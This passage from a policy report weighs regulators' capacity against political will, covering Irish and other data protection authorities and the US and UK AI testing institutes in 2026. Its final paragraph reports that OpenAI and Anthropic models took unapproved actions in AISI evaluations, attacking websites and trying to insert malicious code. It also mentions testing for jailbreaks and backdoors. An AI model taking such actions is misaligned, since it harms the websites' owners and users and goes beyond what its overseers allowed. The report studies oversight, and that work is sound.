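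Even so, the 2019 law did not undo the earlier convictions, so the money spent on the KPK was not wasted. Its history also suggests that survival is a poor measure of success. Transparency International notes that resistance tends to grow as an agency becomes more active, so an agency that has met no resistance in 20 years may never have threatened anyone important.

### Bank supervisors with strong powers

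Giving an agency more power does not necessarily make it more useful. Barth, Caprio and Levine's *Bank Regulation and Supervision* (2002) surveyed regulators in 107 countries, mostly about the rules in force in 1999. It compared those rules with how much banks lent, how efficient they were, how many of their loans went bad, and whether the country had suffered a banking crisis.

Countries whose supervisors had stronger powers did no better on any of these measures. The supervisors' independence also made no clear difference to lending, efficiency or bad loans. Countries whose rules forced banks to publish accurate information and encouraged private investors to monitor them tended to have more lending and fewer bad loans, but not fewer crises.

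The effect of official power seemed to depend on how free the press was. Barth and colleagues scored each country on the openness of its media and estimated the following relationship:

change in bank lending = −0.09 + (0.06 × media openness)

A standard increase in supervisors' powers is associated with less lending in countries that score below 1.5 on openness and more lending in countries that score above it. The estimated change is a fall equal to 9 percent of annual output for South Korea, which scored about 0, and a rise of about 7 percent for France, which scored 2.7. Where journalists can report freely, a supervisor who misuses strong powers is presumably more likely to get caught.

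Beck, Demirgüç-Kunt and Levine (2005), in *Bank Supervision and Corruption in Lending*, examined a more direct sign of misuse, using a survey that asked more than 2,500 firms in 37 countries whether corrupt bank officials were an obstacle to their business. They measured supervisory power by how many of 14 legal powers each country's supervisors held, such as removing a bank's managers or stopping its dividends. The estimated chance that a firm called corruption a major obstacle rose from 6.8 percent in a country with fairly weak powers to 9.2 percent in one with fairly strong powers. It fell from 11.1 to 4.9 percent with a similar move towards stronger disclosure rules and private monitoring.

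The likely mechanism is that a supervisor who can dismiss a bank's managers can also pressure them to lend to a politician's friends. However, the link between power and corruption was no longer statistically significant when Beck and colleagues controlled for each country's overall corruption or how well its legal system worked. Countries with weak institutions tend to give their supervisors stronger formal powers, and the weak institutions may be what causes corrupt lending. The safer conclusion is that stronger powers did not reduce corruption, even in well-governed countries.

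Disclosure clearly reduced corruption only in the 22 countries with the strongest legal systems, probably because investors elsewhere could do little with what they learned.

Both studies measured the powers supervisors had on paper, not how often they used them. In Beck and colleagues' sample, Singapore had the lowest score for supervisory power and the United States the highest, yet few bankers would call Singapore's regulator weak. The results therefore provide little evidence about the value of hiring more or better supervisors. They do suggest that a funder should hesitate to support stronger powers for an agency unless people outside it can see how it uses them.

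### Electricity and telecoms regulators

The record of utility regulators is more encouraging. John Cubbin and Jon Stern compared electricity industries in 28 developing economies from 1980 to 2001. Countries with better-governed regulators, such as those with autonomy from a ministry and their own source of income, had more generating capacity per person. The advantage grew as the regulators gained experience. They may have needed time to learn the job and earn investors' trust, but countries that reformed early may also have differed in other ways.

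Estache warns that much of the research on infrastructure reform shows correlation rather than causation. He also attributes the success of telecoms reform largely to technology that kept cutting costs, so regulators deserve only part of the credit.

The political system around a regulator also matters. Several studies that Estache and Wren-Lewis review found less investment in electricity and telecoms in countries with fewer checks and balances. In Jamaica, independence may even have done harm. Phone companies there had worked under a detailed licence and trusted the courts to enforce it. In the 1960s the government replaced this system with an independent regulator and relied less on the courts. Investment fell sharply, probably because the companies feared that the regulator would misuse its discretion.

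Several Indian states copied other countries' laws on independent electricity regulators, expecting the regulators to raise prices enough to cover costs. The regulators could not withstand the political and social pressure to keep prices low. *Building State Capability* treats this as a case of "premature load bearing", which means giving a new organisation a task that would strain even an established one. The Indian regulators had to start with the most unpopular decision in their field, before they had allies or a reputation to protect them.

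### Regulators above the national level

If national politicians keep interfering, several countries can share a regulator. Estache and Wren-Lewis see several possible advantages in this, though their argument rests mostly on economic theory:

- **Expertise:** countries with few specialists can pool them.
- **Lobbying:** a company with great influence in one capital has to compete with interests from many countries.
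- **Commitment:** one new government cannot easily change rules that several countries have agreed on.
- **Information:** a company gains less from bribing a national inspector to hide a fault if a second agency is likely to report it.

The last advantage holds even if the shared regulator is no more honest than the national one, as long as the two gather information separately and do not collude. An AI developer would find it harder to hide a bad test result if a national institute and an international one had both tested the model.

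Under the theory, a shared regulator also carries several risks. Governments may refuse to shrink their own regulators, which would spread the same few experts more thinly. The shared regulator may know too little about local conditions, and national regulators may collect less information once they no longer make the decisions. They may even hide facts to protect a company that provides jobs and tax revenue at home. National politicians can blame the shared regulator for their own failures. A large member state may come to dominate it, particularly if there is no strong court or parliament at the same level. The shared regulator may also press every country to adopt the same institutions, which is one way mimicry spreads.

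The EU avoids some of these problems because it has a court and an elected parliament. A single member state that wants to protect its own AI company cannot order the AI Office to drop a case. But a shared regulator helps much less when its members share a reason to hold back. American tariffs would hurt most of the EU at once, so moving enforcement from Paris or Berlin to Brussels does not remove the fear of them.

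### Whether failed agencies prove that capacity is useless

The poor record of independent agencies is weak evidence that funding them is pointless when leaders are unwilling, because many of the failed agencies never had much capacity. The West African governments that interfered with their anti-corruption agencies also kept them short of money, so these cases don't show how a well-funded agency would have performed under the same leaders. U4 notes that anti-corruption agencies differ widely in their mandates, staffing and independence, and that some cannot investigate or prosecute at all. Their average record is therefore a poor guide to how any particular agency will perform.

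Some verdicts on anti-corruption agencies may also have come too early. The World Bank's 2011 *World Development Report* estimated that countries need 27 years on average to bring corruption under reasonable control (cited in USAID, 2023). A donor who judges an agency after a three-year project will therefore nearly always be disappointed. Even the average agency in a 2025 survey of 50 agencies in 46 countries was only 19 years old (anticor.world, 2025).

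But patience can become an excuse for continued failure. Pritchett and colleagues say that training and extra money are attractive responses to failure but can let it continue for decades. They calculate that 15 of the world's weakest states, at their past rate of progress, would need an average of 672 years to match Singapore's government. This is a crude projection, but it shows that a promise of eventual success means little without earlier signs of progress.

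A fairer test of capacity would compare agencies with nearly the same powers and legal independence but very different budgets. Europe's data protection authorities come close to meeting these conditions.

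## Giving data protection authorities more money and staff

A data protection authority enforces the law on personal data, such as hospital files and phone location records. Since May 2018, the EU's authorities have applied the same law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets them order a company to change how it handles data and fine it up to 4 percent of its worldwide turnover. According to FRA, the EU's agency for fundamental rights, each authority must have a separate budget and choose its own staff. Budgets vary widely. *5 years GDPR crisis* (2023), a report by the Irish civil liberties group ICCL, counted ten national authorities with less than €2 million a year.

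Data protection authorities are the closest precedent for AI regulators because they regulate many of the same companies. A company answers mainly to a "lead authority" in the country where it has its European headquarters. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which had 110 staff at the end of 2018, is the lead authority for Google, Meta, Apple, Microsoft and TikTok.

### Ireland's record

Ireland's government has raised the commission's budget every year since the GDPR took effect. The commission had 190 staff at the end of 2021, according to Arthur Cox's *The Data Protection Commission’s 2021 Annual Report*, and 295 at the end of 2025, according to the Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The last column below shows how much of each year's fines the commission had collected by April 2026.

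| Year | Budget (€m) | Returned unspent (€m) | Number of fines | Total fined (€m) | Collected (€m) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | 11.7 | 3.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2019 | 15.3 | 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2020 | 16.9 | 4.7 | 6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2021 | 19.1 | 4.3 | 5 | 225.3 | 0.3 |
| 2022 | 23.2 | 6.3 | 8 | 1,077.6 | 17.6 |
| 2023 | 26.2 | 9.0 | 7 | 1,551.8 | 1.3 |
| 2024 | 28.1 | 8.7 | 5 | 652.1 | 0.04 |
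| 2025 | 29.4 | – | 4 | 530.8 | 0.1 |

The data on fines come from the Data Protection Commission's *Fines*, a public list of every penalty. Most of the budget figures come from ministers' parliamentary answers (Oireachtas, 2021; Oireachtas, 2023) and the Comptroller and Auditor General's *Appropriation Account 2024 Vote 44 Data Protection Commission*.

The value of the Data Protection Commission's fines rose sharply after 2020, but their number did not. The commission imposed six fines when it had about 150 staff and four when it had almost twice as many. The number of fines is a crude measure, since an inquiry into TikTok's data transfers to China takes far more work than one into a lost file. The commission also concluded 11,734 individual cases in 2025, 12 percent more than in 2024, but new cases rose by 45 percent to 16,160, according to its *Annual Report 2025* summary.

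It is hard to blame the small budget alone, because the commission did not spend all of it. Between 2018 and 2024 it returned about €41 million, almost 30 percent of what it received. For 2020 it asked for an extra €5.9 million, got €1.6 million and complained publicly, as The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission ‘disappointed’ at budget allocation* (2019) reported. At the end of 2020 it returned €4.7 million. The minister, quoted in Sinn Féin's *Concerns raised around Data Protection Commission recruitment*, attributed this to slower hiring during the pandemic. That is plausible for 2020, but the largest surpluses came in 2023 and 2024.

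But the commission did not fully control its own hiring. The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission sought €10m budget increase to beef up staff numbers* (2025) reports that the department that controls public spending told it to stop recruiting for four to six weeks in 2025. The commission also pointed out that the European Commission had 270 people working on a single law, the Digital Services Act, with a supporting budget of €55 million. The Irish commission asked for €10 million more for 2026 and got €3 million. The government had budgeted generously for years, but the number of investigators grew more slowly than the budget suggested.

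Some inquiries have been very slow. The commission opened one into Google's use of location data in February 2020 and imposed a €403 million fine in September 2026 (Data Protection Commission, 2026). A case about Tinder took almost seven years. These cases may exaggerate the problem, because cases that finish late are slow by definition. An inquiry that began in May 2024 into abandoned paper medical records took 27 months and included 12 site inspections.

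### Why the fines remain unpaid

By September 2026 the commission had imposed about €4.5 billion in fines and collected barely €20 million, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). The gap is mainly due to Irish law rather than a lack of will. A fine becomes payable only after a court confirms it, and an appeal blocks collection until the case ends. In April 2026 every fine above €17 million was under appeal. Smaller organisations mostly paid, including a credit union that owed €5,000.

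A fine under appeal can still affect a company. Meta's main Irish business had set aside about €4 billion for possible regulatory fines by the end of 2025, according to The Irish Times' *Meta’s Irish arm sets aside €4bn to deal with data breach fines* (2026). But Meta can use that money in the meantime, and the same business took in €98.6 billion in 2025.

The courts have begun to decide the big cases. In June 2026 Ireland's High Court upheld a €530 million fine on TikTok but told the commission to reconsider its order suspending data transfers to China (Stanciuc 2026, *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok’s China data-transfer ban*). That order may well have mattered more to TikTok than the fine, since obeying it would have meant changing how the company operates.

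More investigators could not have collected the fines any sooner, though more lawyers might have helped a little. A law requiring companies to deposit their fines while they appeal would probably help much more.

### When other countries overrule Ireland

The European Data Protection Board, on which all the national authorities sit, can overrule a lead authority in a case that affects people across the EU. After investigating, the lead authority sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If it rejects a serious objection, the dispute goes to the board, which normally needs a two-thirds majority to settle it. The lead authority must then issue a final decision that follows the board's ruling.

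The board's published rulings show what Ireland had originally proposed. In four cases the final penalty was much higher:

| Case | Ireland's draft | Final fine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Twitter: handling of a data breach (2020) | €135,000 to €275,000 | €450,000 |
| WhatsApp: what it told people about their data (2021) | €30 million to €50 million | €225 million |
| Facebook and Instagram: legal basis for personalised advertising (2022) | €46 million to €59 million in total | €390 million |
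| Facebook: transfers of data to the United States (2023) | No fine | €1.2 billion |

These increases come to at least €1.7 billion, or about 60 percent of all the fines Ireland had imposed by the end of 2023. ICCL calculated that the board had overruled three quarters of Ireland's EU-level decisions, seeking tougher enforcement. It had overruled only one other country, once.

A lack of staff cannot explain why Ireland's commission proposed no fine in the 2023 Facebook case. It had already investigated the company, found a violation and drafted an order to stop the transfers, so adding a fine would have taken very little extra work. The commission argued that a fine on top of the order would be disproportionate. That is a respectable legal position, but a majority of the board disagreed, and the board had also found Ireland's earlier drafts too lenient.

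The procedure has a serious gap, because the board cannot correct a draft that the lead authority never sends. ICCL's *2021 DPA report* found that 98 percent of the major cases referred to Ireland were still unresolved. A lead authority that wanted to protect a company could delay its draft. Companies can also challenge the board in court, and WhatsApp won a case over the board's oversight that the law firm Schjødt calls a landmark.

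National authorities can sometimes act without going through Ireland. France fined Google €325 million in 2025 under its own rules on cookies and electronic marketing, according to the EDPB's *Cookies and advertisements inserted between emails*. Italy's authority opened an investigation in 2025 into a Facebook feature that suggested photos from users' private galleries. It fined Meta €805 million in November 2026, according to News.at's *Meta muss in Italien 805 Millionen Euro Strafe zahlen*. The case was narrower than many of Ireland's, but it shows that a European authority can investigate and fine Meta in under two years.

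### Starved at first, or funded but reluctant?

Ireland's defenders can say that its data protection commission started with far too little money and staff for a job that became enormous. The *2020 DPA Report* (2020) from Brave, which makes a privacy-focused web browser, found that complaints to the commission were accelerating while increases in its budget and staff were slowing. The law was also new, so nobody knew how courts would treat large fines, and a careless decision could have been overturned on appeal. The first big inquiries opened in late 2018, so even a well-staffed regulator might not have finished many before 2021.

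The record since 2023 supports this view. Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined LinkedIn €310 million and Meta €251 million in 2024, then TikTok €530 million in 2025, and no other authority objected to its draft decisions. This may partly reflect learning, but the commission may also have worked out what the board would accept and proposed that from the start.

Critics reply that Ireland had strong reasons to regulate these companies lightly. Meta's main Irish business alone had a corporation tax charge of €478 million in 2025, about 16 times the commission's budget. That year the government appointed Niamh Sweeney, who had worked on public policy for Facebook and WhatsApp, as a third commissioner. None of this proves that ministers asked the commission to spare anyone, and Sweeney and her two colleagues later signed the €403 million decision against Google. Ireland also had an economic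 interest in stricter regulation, because a reputation for weak regulation was becoming an embarrassment. In its request for more money in 2025, the commission complained of an "unfair" narrative that it was soft on big technology companies.

Both accounts are probably partly right, but about different stages of the work. A shortage of investigators and experience reasonably explains the slow start, but not the low penalties in finished drafts. Reluctance, or at least excessive caution, explains those better. Pressure from the board seems to be the main reason fines rose after 2020, although the first large cases would have reached a decision around then anyway. The extra money helped the commission keep producing decisions, but there is little sign that it made the commission tougher.

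Even so, the board could raise penalties only because Irish investigators had built the cases. Ireland's spending on staff was therefore useful even where Ireland was hesitant, because authorities in other countries could insist on a stronger outcome.

### Budgets and fines across Europe

A funder can learn very little about the effect of funding by comparing countries' total fines. DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026) puts fines across Europe at €7.1 billion by January 2026, of which Ireland imposed €4.04 billion. Ireland leads by so much because many technology companies have their European headquarters there.

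The share of cases that end in a fine is a little more informative. *Only 1.3% of cases before EU DPAs result in a fine*, by noyb, an Austrian group that brings many privacy complaints, gives this share for 2018 to 2023. Slovakia's authority imposed fines in 6.84 percent of its cases, Bulgaria's in 4.19 percent, Ireland's in 0.26 percent, France's in 0.10 percent and the Netherlands' in 0.03 percent. The French and Dutch authorities are much better funded than the Slovak and Bulgarian ones, so money does not guarantee frequent fines. But the measure counts a €1,500 fine the same as a €1.2 billion fine, and an authority that makes complaining easy will have a lower rate.

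*Data Protection Gatekeepers post-GDPR* examines the relationship between capacity and will more directly, using a survey of 18 authorities, interviews and other records to compare how strict each authority meant to be with what it did. Almost half had a strategy of strong deterrence, but many of those lacked the resources or expertise to carry it out. With more money, they could plausibly enforce more. Before funding authorities that preferred a softer approach, a funder would need to know why they chose it. Because the study covers only 18 authorities, many of which described themselves, it can identify patterns but cannot estimate how much more enforcement an extra million euros would produce.

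The authorities mostly blame a lack of resources. FRA's *Lack of resources undermine EU data protection enforcement* reports that too little money, too few staff and a growing workload hamper most of them. The authorities have an interest in saying so, but ICCL found very small budgets, which make the complaint believable in many countries. Technical expertise was also scarce. ICCL's 2021 report classed fewer than one in ten of the authorities' staff as technology specialists.

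### Nigeria's two cases against Meta

Regulators in poorer countries have sometimes moved faster than Ireland's. Nigeria created its data protection commission in 2023, and the commission began investigating Meta that September. Seventeen months later it ordered the company to pay $32.8 million, get users' clear consent before using their data for targeted advertising, and stop sending data abroad without approval. The case concerned more than 60 million people.

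According to *Inside Nigeria's Deal to Write Off $32.8 Million Fine Against Meta* (2026), a Premium Times investigation carried by allAfrica, Meta threatened to shut down its services in Nigeria and asked the Federal High Court to suspend the orders. The judge refused to suspend them before hearing both sides. On the day in October 2025 when the court was due to rule, the two sides announced that they would settle. The court approved their agreement a month later, so it never decided whether the commission had been right.

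Meta paid no fine and admitted no wrongdoing, but agreed to cover the commission's legal fees. The commission cancelled all its orders. In their place, Meta promised its "best endeavours" to improve its data protection and follow rules that Nigerian law already imposed on it. The public learned the terms only when the newspaper obtained the documents.

The fine equalled roughly an hour and a half of Meta's worldwide revenue, so Meta was probably more worried about the orders, which affected its advertising business. The commission's spokesperson defended the deal as a balance between regulation and economic growth and said its aim was "to promote businesses, not to spoil businesses". The commission may also have feared losing in court, since Meta argued that it had not received a fair hearing. Whatever its reasons, the commission had the capacity to investigate Meta and issue detailed orders,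 but dropped the orders before a court could rule on them.

Nigeria's competition and consumer regulator, the FCCPC, persisted for longer. It imposed a $220 million penalty on Meta and WhatsApp over their treatment of Nigerian users' data, and the companies appealed to a specialist tribunal. In April 2025 the tribunal sided with the regulator on nearly every disputed point, according to the FCCPC (2025). *Tribunal orders Meta, WhatsApp to pay FCCPC $220 million fine* (Nairametrics, 2025) reports that the companies were given 60 days to pay the penalty and $35,000 towards the cost of the investigation. Unlike the data protection commission, the FCCPC won a ruling that its powers extended to these companies, which should help it in later cases.

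### Kenya and Worldcoin

Kenya's data protection office acted against Worldcoin, a project that gave people cryptocurrency for scans of their eyes. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, co-founded the company behind it, Tools for Humanity. In August 2023 a Nairobi court ordered a halt to new data collection at the regulator's request, according to JURIST's *Kenya High Court halts Worldcoin data processing amid privacy concerns* (2023). The authorities cancelled Worldcoin's registration the following month, as Nation's *Worldcoin intrigues of data privacy* reports.

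The High Court made the decisive order in May 2025, in a case brought by the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan organisation that defends the constitution. The court gave the company seven days to delete the Kenyans' data and told the regulator to supervise. In January 2026 the regulator announced that the company had deleted all of it (Kagonye, 2026, *Why Worldcoin has deleted data collected from Kenyans*).

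Nobody outside the process can be sure that Worldcoin deleted the data. Dawan Africa's *Worldcoin confirms deletion of Kenyans’ biometric data after court ruling* notes that independent public verification has been limited, although members of parliament had asked how anyone would check. Still, Kenya's action achieved more than the Nigerian data commission's settlement with Meta. The courts played a large part, and Worldcoin had less leverage than Meta. Few Kenyans would have missed Worldcoin, while a shutdown of Facebook and Instagram would have angered millions of Nigerian voters and small businesses.

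### What these authorities do about AI

Data protection law applies to AI mainly through the information developers use to train models. In July 2024 Brazil's authority ordered Meta to stop training AI on Brazilians' posts and threatened a daily fine of 50,000 reais (about $9,000). Meta suspended the practice. The authority lifted the ban about two months later, after Meta agreed to inform users and make it easier for them to refuse. The fine was trivial for a business of Meta's size, so the company was presumably more concerned about its position in one of its largest markets. Ireland's much larger commission opened an inquiry in 2025 into the use of posts on X to train AI.

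Other authorities have mostly issued guidance. Colombia's published instructions in 2024 on handling personal data in AI systems, and Nigeria's included AI in the detailed rules it issued in 2025. Lawyers who already know the field can write such documents at little expense, and companies can learn from them what the authority expects, but issuing them is not yet evidence that the authorities can make companies comply.

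In Brazil and Kenya, these authorities could use their existing powers to object to how a company had obtained people's data, without having to test its model or show that its technology was dangerous. That makes data protection law a practical starting point for a country with no AI regulator. It is less useful against risks that do not depend on personal data, such as a model that helps people break into computer systems.

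Checking compliance would take more technical skill. Kenya's regulator had to confirm that a foreign company had erased a database. Confirming that a company had removed the influence of illegally collected data from a trained model would be harder. A donor could pay for a small team of engineers to do these checks for several African or Latin American authorities, which could not each afford their own team. Like Brazil's municipal auditors, the team should report to the courts as well as to the regulator.

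## Funding institutes that test AI but cannot give orders

Unlike data protection authorities, the best-known public bodies that test AI, CAISI in the United States and AISI in the United Kingdom, cannot order a company to change what it does. Both employ people who understand advanced models, and both depend on developers' cooperation. They differ in funding and in how their governments treat them. Two institutes are too few to separate the effects of the two, but several of CAISI's setbacks in 2026 clearly had nothing to do with money.

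### Budgets, staff and access

Journalists put AISI's budget at between six and eight times CAISI's, and their estimates differ mainly over whether to include a loan to CAISI. Congress gives CAISI $10 million a year. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* also counts $5 million a year from a $10 million federal technology fund loan that CAISI is spending over two years. Reporter.gr's *«Μπλόκο» σε OpenAI και Anthropic πριν δώσουν νέα μοντέλα AI στη Βρετανία* puts AISI's budget at about £66 million a year (about $86 million at $1.30 to the pound), out of £240 million that the British government allocated in 2025.

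| How CAISI's budget is counted | CAISI | AISI | AISI's budget as a multiple |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Money from Congress only | $10 million | $86 million | 8.6 |
| With half of the loan | $15 million | $86 million | 5.7 |

AISI also has more than three times as many staff, according to Transformer. It can therefore spend somewhat more per employee, which helps when testers need expensive computing and could earn far more at an AI company.

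CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its tasks, which include unclassified tests of whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. CAISI also compares American models with foreign ones and looks for hidden backdoors in the latter. It is also meant to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments, so it is partly an advocate for the industry it tests.

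CAISI examines unreleased models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*. It does so under voluntary agreements. AISI also routinely tests models before release, and its access is voluntary too. Neither institute can penalise a developer that refuses.

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found, according to Transformer. This is weak evidence about CAISI's skill, because CAISI may have passed on findings that the developers did not publish, and a team a third the size of AISI's would find fewer faults anyway. CAISI had also done well before. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day.

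### CAISI's 2026

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became CAISI's director. The White House forced him out four days later. Some officials attributed his removal to the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report that Hindustan Times carried. Chris Fall, a former Department of Energy official, replaced him. In May the White House told CAISI to take down an announcement that it would test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI.

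On June 2 President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI that directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, to develop a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The head of the NSA would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. About a week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government carried out the order. CAISI continued testing internally.

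Senator Ted Budd, a Republican like the president, objected to the halt in a letter of June 26 (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He supported the NSA's role but asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He argued that CAISI's findings helped other researchers and made American businesses aware of flaws in Chinese models.

CAISI published one more assessment, on July 17, of the Chinese model GLM-5.2. It did not need the developer's permission because the model is open-weight, so anyone can download and run it. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model as probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with overall abilities similar to those of an OpenAI model about six months older. The assessment also reports that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow it to help develop cyberattacks, and that it blocks fewer sensitive biology questions than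 American models do.

Three days later the Commerce Department confirmed, without giving a reason, that Fall had resigned after three months in the post. According to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026), a department official said everyone had understood from the start that the appointment was temporary, and the department expected to name a successor within weeks. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, filled in and was still doing both jobs in November. Also in July, the White House introduced Gold Eagle, a programme for coordinating reports of software vulnerabilities across the government. The named participants included the Commerce Department but not CAISI, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*.

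In August members of Congress began asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Industry pressure often weakens regulators, but by then OpenAI had asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. OpenAI may have valued CAISI's expertise, or it may have preferred a powerless civilian body to the security agencies that might otherwise do the testing and could delay a launch.

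By October the government had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after Trump's preferred term for AI. That month Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology policy director. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISI officials to report informally to one of its offices.

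The Associated Press also wrote that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, which is a slight overstatement. In October CAISI issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), written with the NSA and CISA. It sets out ten voluntary practices for developers whose AI agents take significant actions without being told to, including notifying the government and sharing information with the public. CAISI is also NIST's contact for comments, open until February 2027, on draft guidance for measuring how much AI increases people's ability to do harm.

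CAISI would therefore look reasonably healthy if judged by the number of its publications. It still gives developers general advice, but it no longer tells the public how individual American models perform.

### National security and closeness to the president

The government has a serious case for keeping some results secret. By 2026 the best models could carry out cyberattacks, and a detailed report on how to get past a model's safeguards could help an attacker before the developer fixed them. The NSA knows more about hacking than a small standards office does, and it can work with classified information about the government's weaknesses.

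This argument is a better reason to delay reports or leave out details than to stop publishing them. The public learned from the GLM-5.2 assessment that a freely available model would help with cyberattacks, and no developer can recall a model that people have downloaded. A similar summary of an American model, published after the developer had fixed the worst faults, would probably be less dangerous, but it might embarrass an American company or the officials who had allowed the release.

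The timing also weakens the official explanation. Officials told CAISI to stop publishing while they implemented the June order. By the end of July they had finished the order's main product, a voluntary framework for testing models before release. In November CAISI was still not publishing its assessments, and the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about it. More money would not have got the assessments published, since CAISI had already paid for the tests.

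The framework is secret too. Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, requested the text in August under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued, according to Hale's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (2026). The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration then declined to hand over the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's index of what it withheld on October 30. The 30 records total 60 pages and include the seven-page framework, dated July 31.

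The government cited exemptions for classified information, information protected by other laws, and privileged internal documents. Some of the framework may well deserve secrecy, such as the level of hacking skill at which a model becomes subject to it. But Protect Democracy had also asked which legal authority the framework rests on and who its "trusted partners" are, and neither answer would obviously help an attacker. As long as the framework is secret, outsiders cannot judge whether a company has met it or whether officials apply it equally.

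Moving CAISI's officials closer to the president could still do some good. A White House official told The Information that the move was needed because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department, and some people outside government think it could bring CAISI more prominence and money. CAISI's findings had not been reaching the people who made decisions. An earlier proposal, the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, had a similar aim. It recommended making CAISI's director the president's principal adviser on AI risks and giving the centre between $67 million and $155 million a year.

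But that proposal would have written the adviser's role into law and given the adviser the right to send the president warnings and call emergency meetings. An informal arrangement gives the White House influence over the testers without giving them a right to be heard. Critics worry that officials could soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. No public evidence shows that anyone has altered a finding, but such evidence would be hard to find because no reports are being published.

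If the optimists are right, CAISI should have a permanent director, a bigger budget and a visible role in decisions about particular models within a year or so. In November it had no permanent director and still received $10 million a year from Congress. A bill under discussion would raise that to at most $20 million.

### The June export controls

While officials were restricting CAISI's public work, the government took its most forceful action yet against an AI company. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. Anthropic withdrew both from the market, presumably because it could not reliably check every user's nationality. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the restrictions on July 1, saying the company had addressed the government's concerns. The episode took less than three weeks,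 whereas Ireland's data protection commission needed more than six years to fine Google over location data.

The government did this without a law on AI testing. In May, *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) had argued that the administration lacked the authority to make developers submit their models for vetting, and suggested using CAISI's voluntary agreements instead. The most important clause in the order of June 2, according to *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights), said that nothing in the order authorised mandatory licensing. Ten days later, officials used rules designed for sales of sensitive technology abroad to get much the same result.

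Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports a second case soon after. On June 26 OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted. Analysts who agree on little else concluded that the voluntary system was not really voluntary, including in *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, and *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal Center for American Progress.

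CAISI should have been important in these decisions, since it had tested American models for longer than any other part of the government and was part of the department that issued the order. It appears to have tested Anthropic's model only days before the withdrawal. Fall was briefed on what the model could do and held technical meetings with the company and officials. But CAISI's tests seem to have had little effect on the outcome, which Transformer attributes to a struggle for influence among people close to the president, including the Treasury secretary, the White House chief of staff, the former AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders.

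This account relies partly on unnamed sources, and an internal memo might contradict it. CAISI's assessments were no longer public, so outsiders cannot check whether its tests supported the ban, the decision to lift it, or neither.

In June the government had the political will to confront one of the country's most valuable AI companies and put up with the complaints, but it lacked a reliable way to base orders on technical findings. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, called the ban chaotic, and Axios' *AI+ Government* described a "shadow AI policy" of dealing with companies one at a time without clear rules. Under such a policy, a developer has more reason to stay on good terms with the president's advisers than to fix the faults that CAISI finds.

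Good technical findings could have made Washington's action more precise, as they could have with China's blanket factory closures. Washington already had testers, but officials did not have to consult them. A funder who wants an institute's work to influence a forceful government might ask for a rule that officials must obtain a written technical finding before they restrict a model, or within a few days afterward if the danger is urgent. Leaders could still ignore the finding, but they would have to do so on the record.

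### What AISI's findings have changed

AISI has had much more political support than CAISI. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and it works with other parts of the government such as the National Cyber Security Centre. In September 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham argued on a trip to the United Nations that AISI should play a leading part in international AI safety, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

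AISI's clearest results are repairs to particular models. In the September 2025 account that also credited CAISI, OpenAI wrote that AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports on ways around its safeguards, and that some had led to fixes. These fixes are better evidence of effect than a count of tests, though the companies' own staff might have found some of the same faults later.

Developers have good reasons to make such repairs. A flaw in a safeguard is embarrassing and often cheap to fix, and AISI finds it free of charge. Developers have less reason to act on a finding when doing so would delay a profitable release, and there seems to be no public case of a developer cancelling or postponing a launch because of AISI. In August 2026 AISI announced that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had taken unapproved actions during its evaluations, including attacking websites and trying to insert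 malicious code. A developer cannot easily patch behaviour like that. The following month Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, a newer version of its most powerful model, which AISI had not tested.

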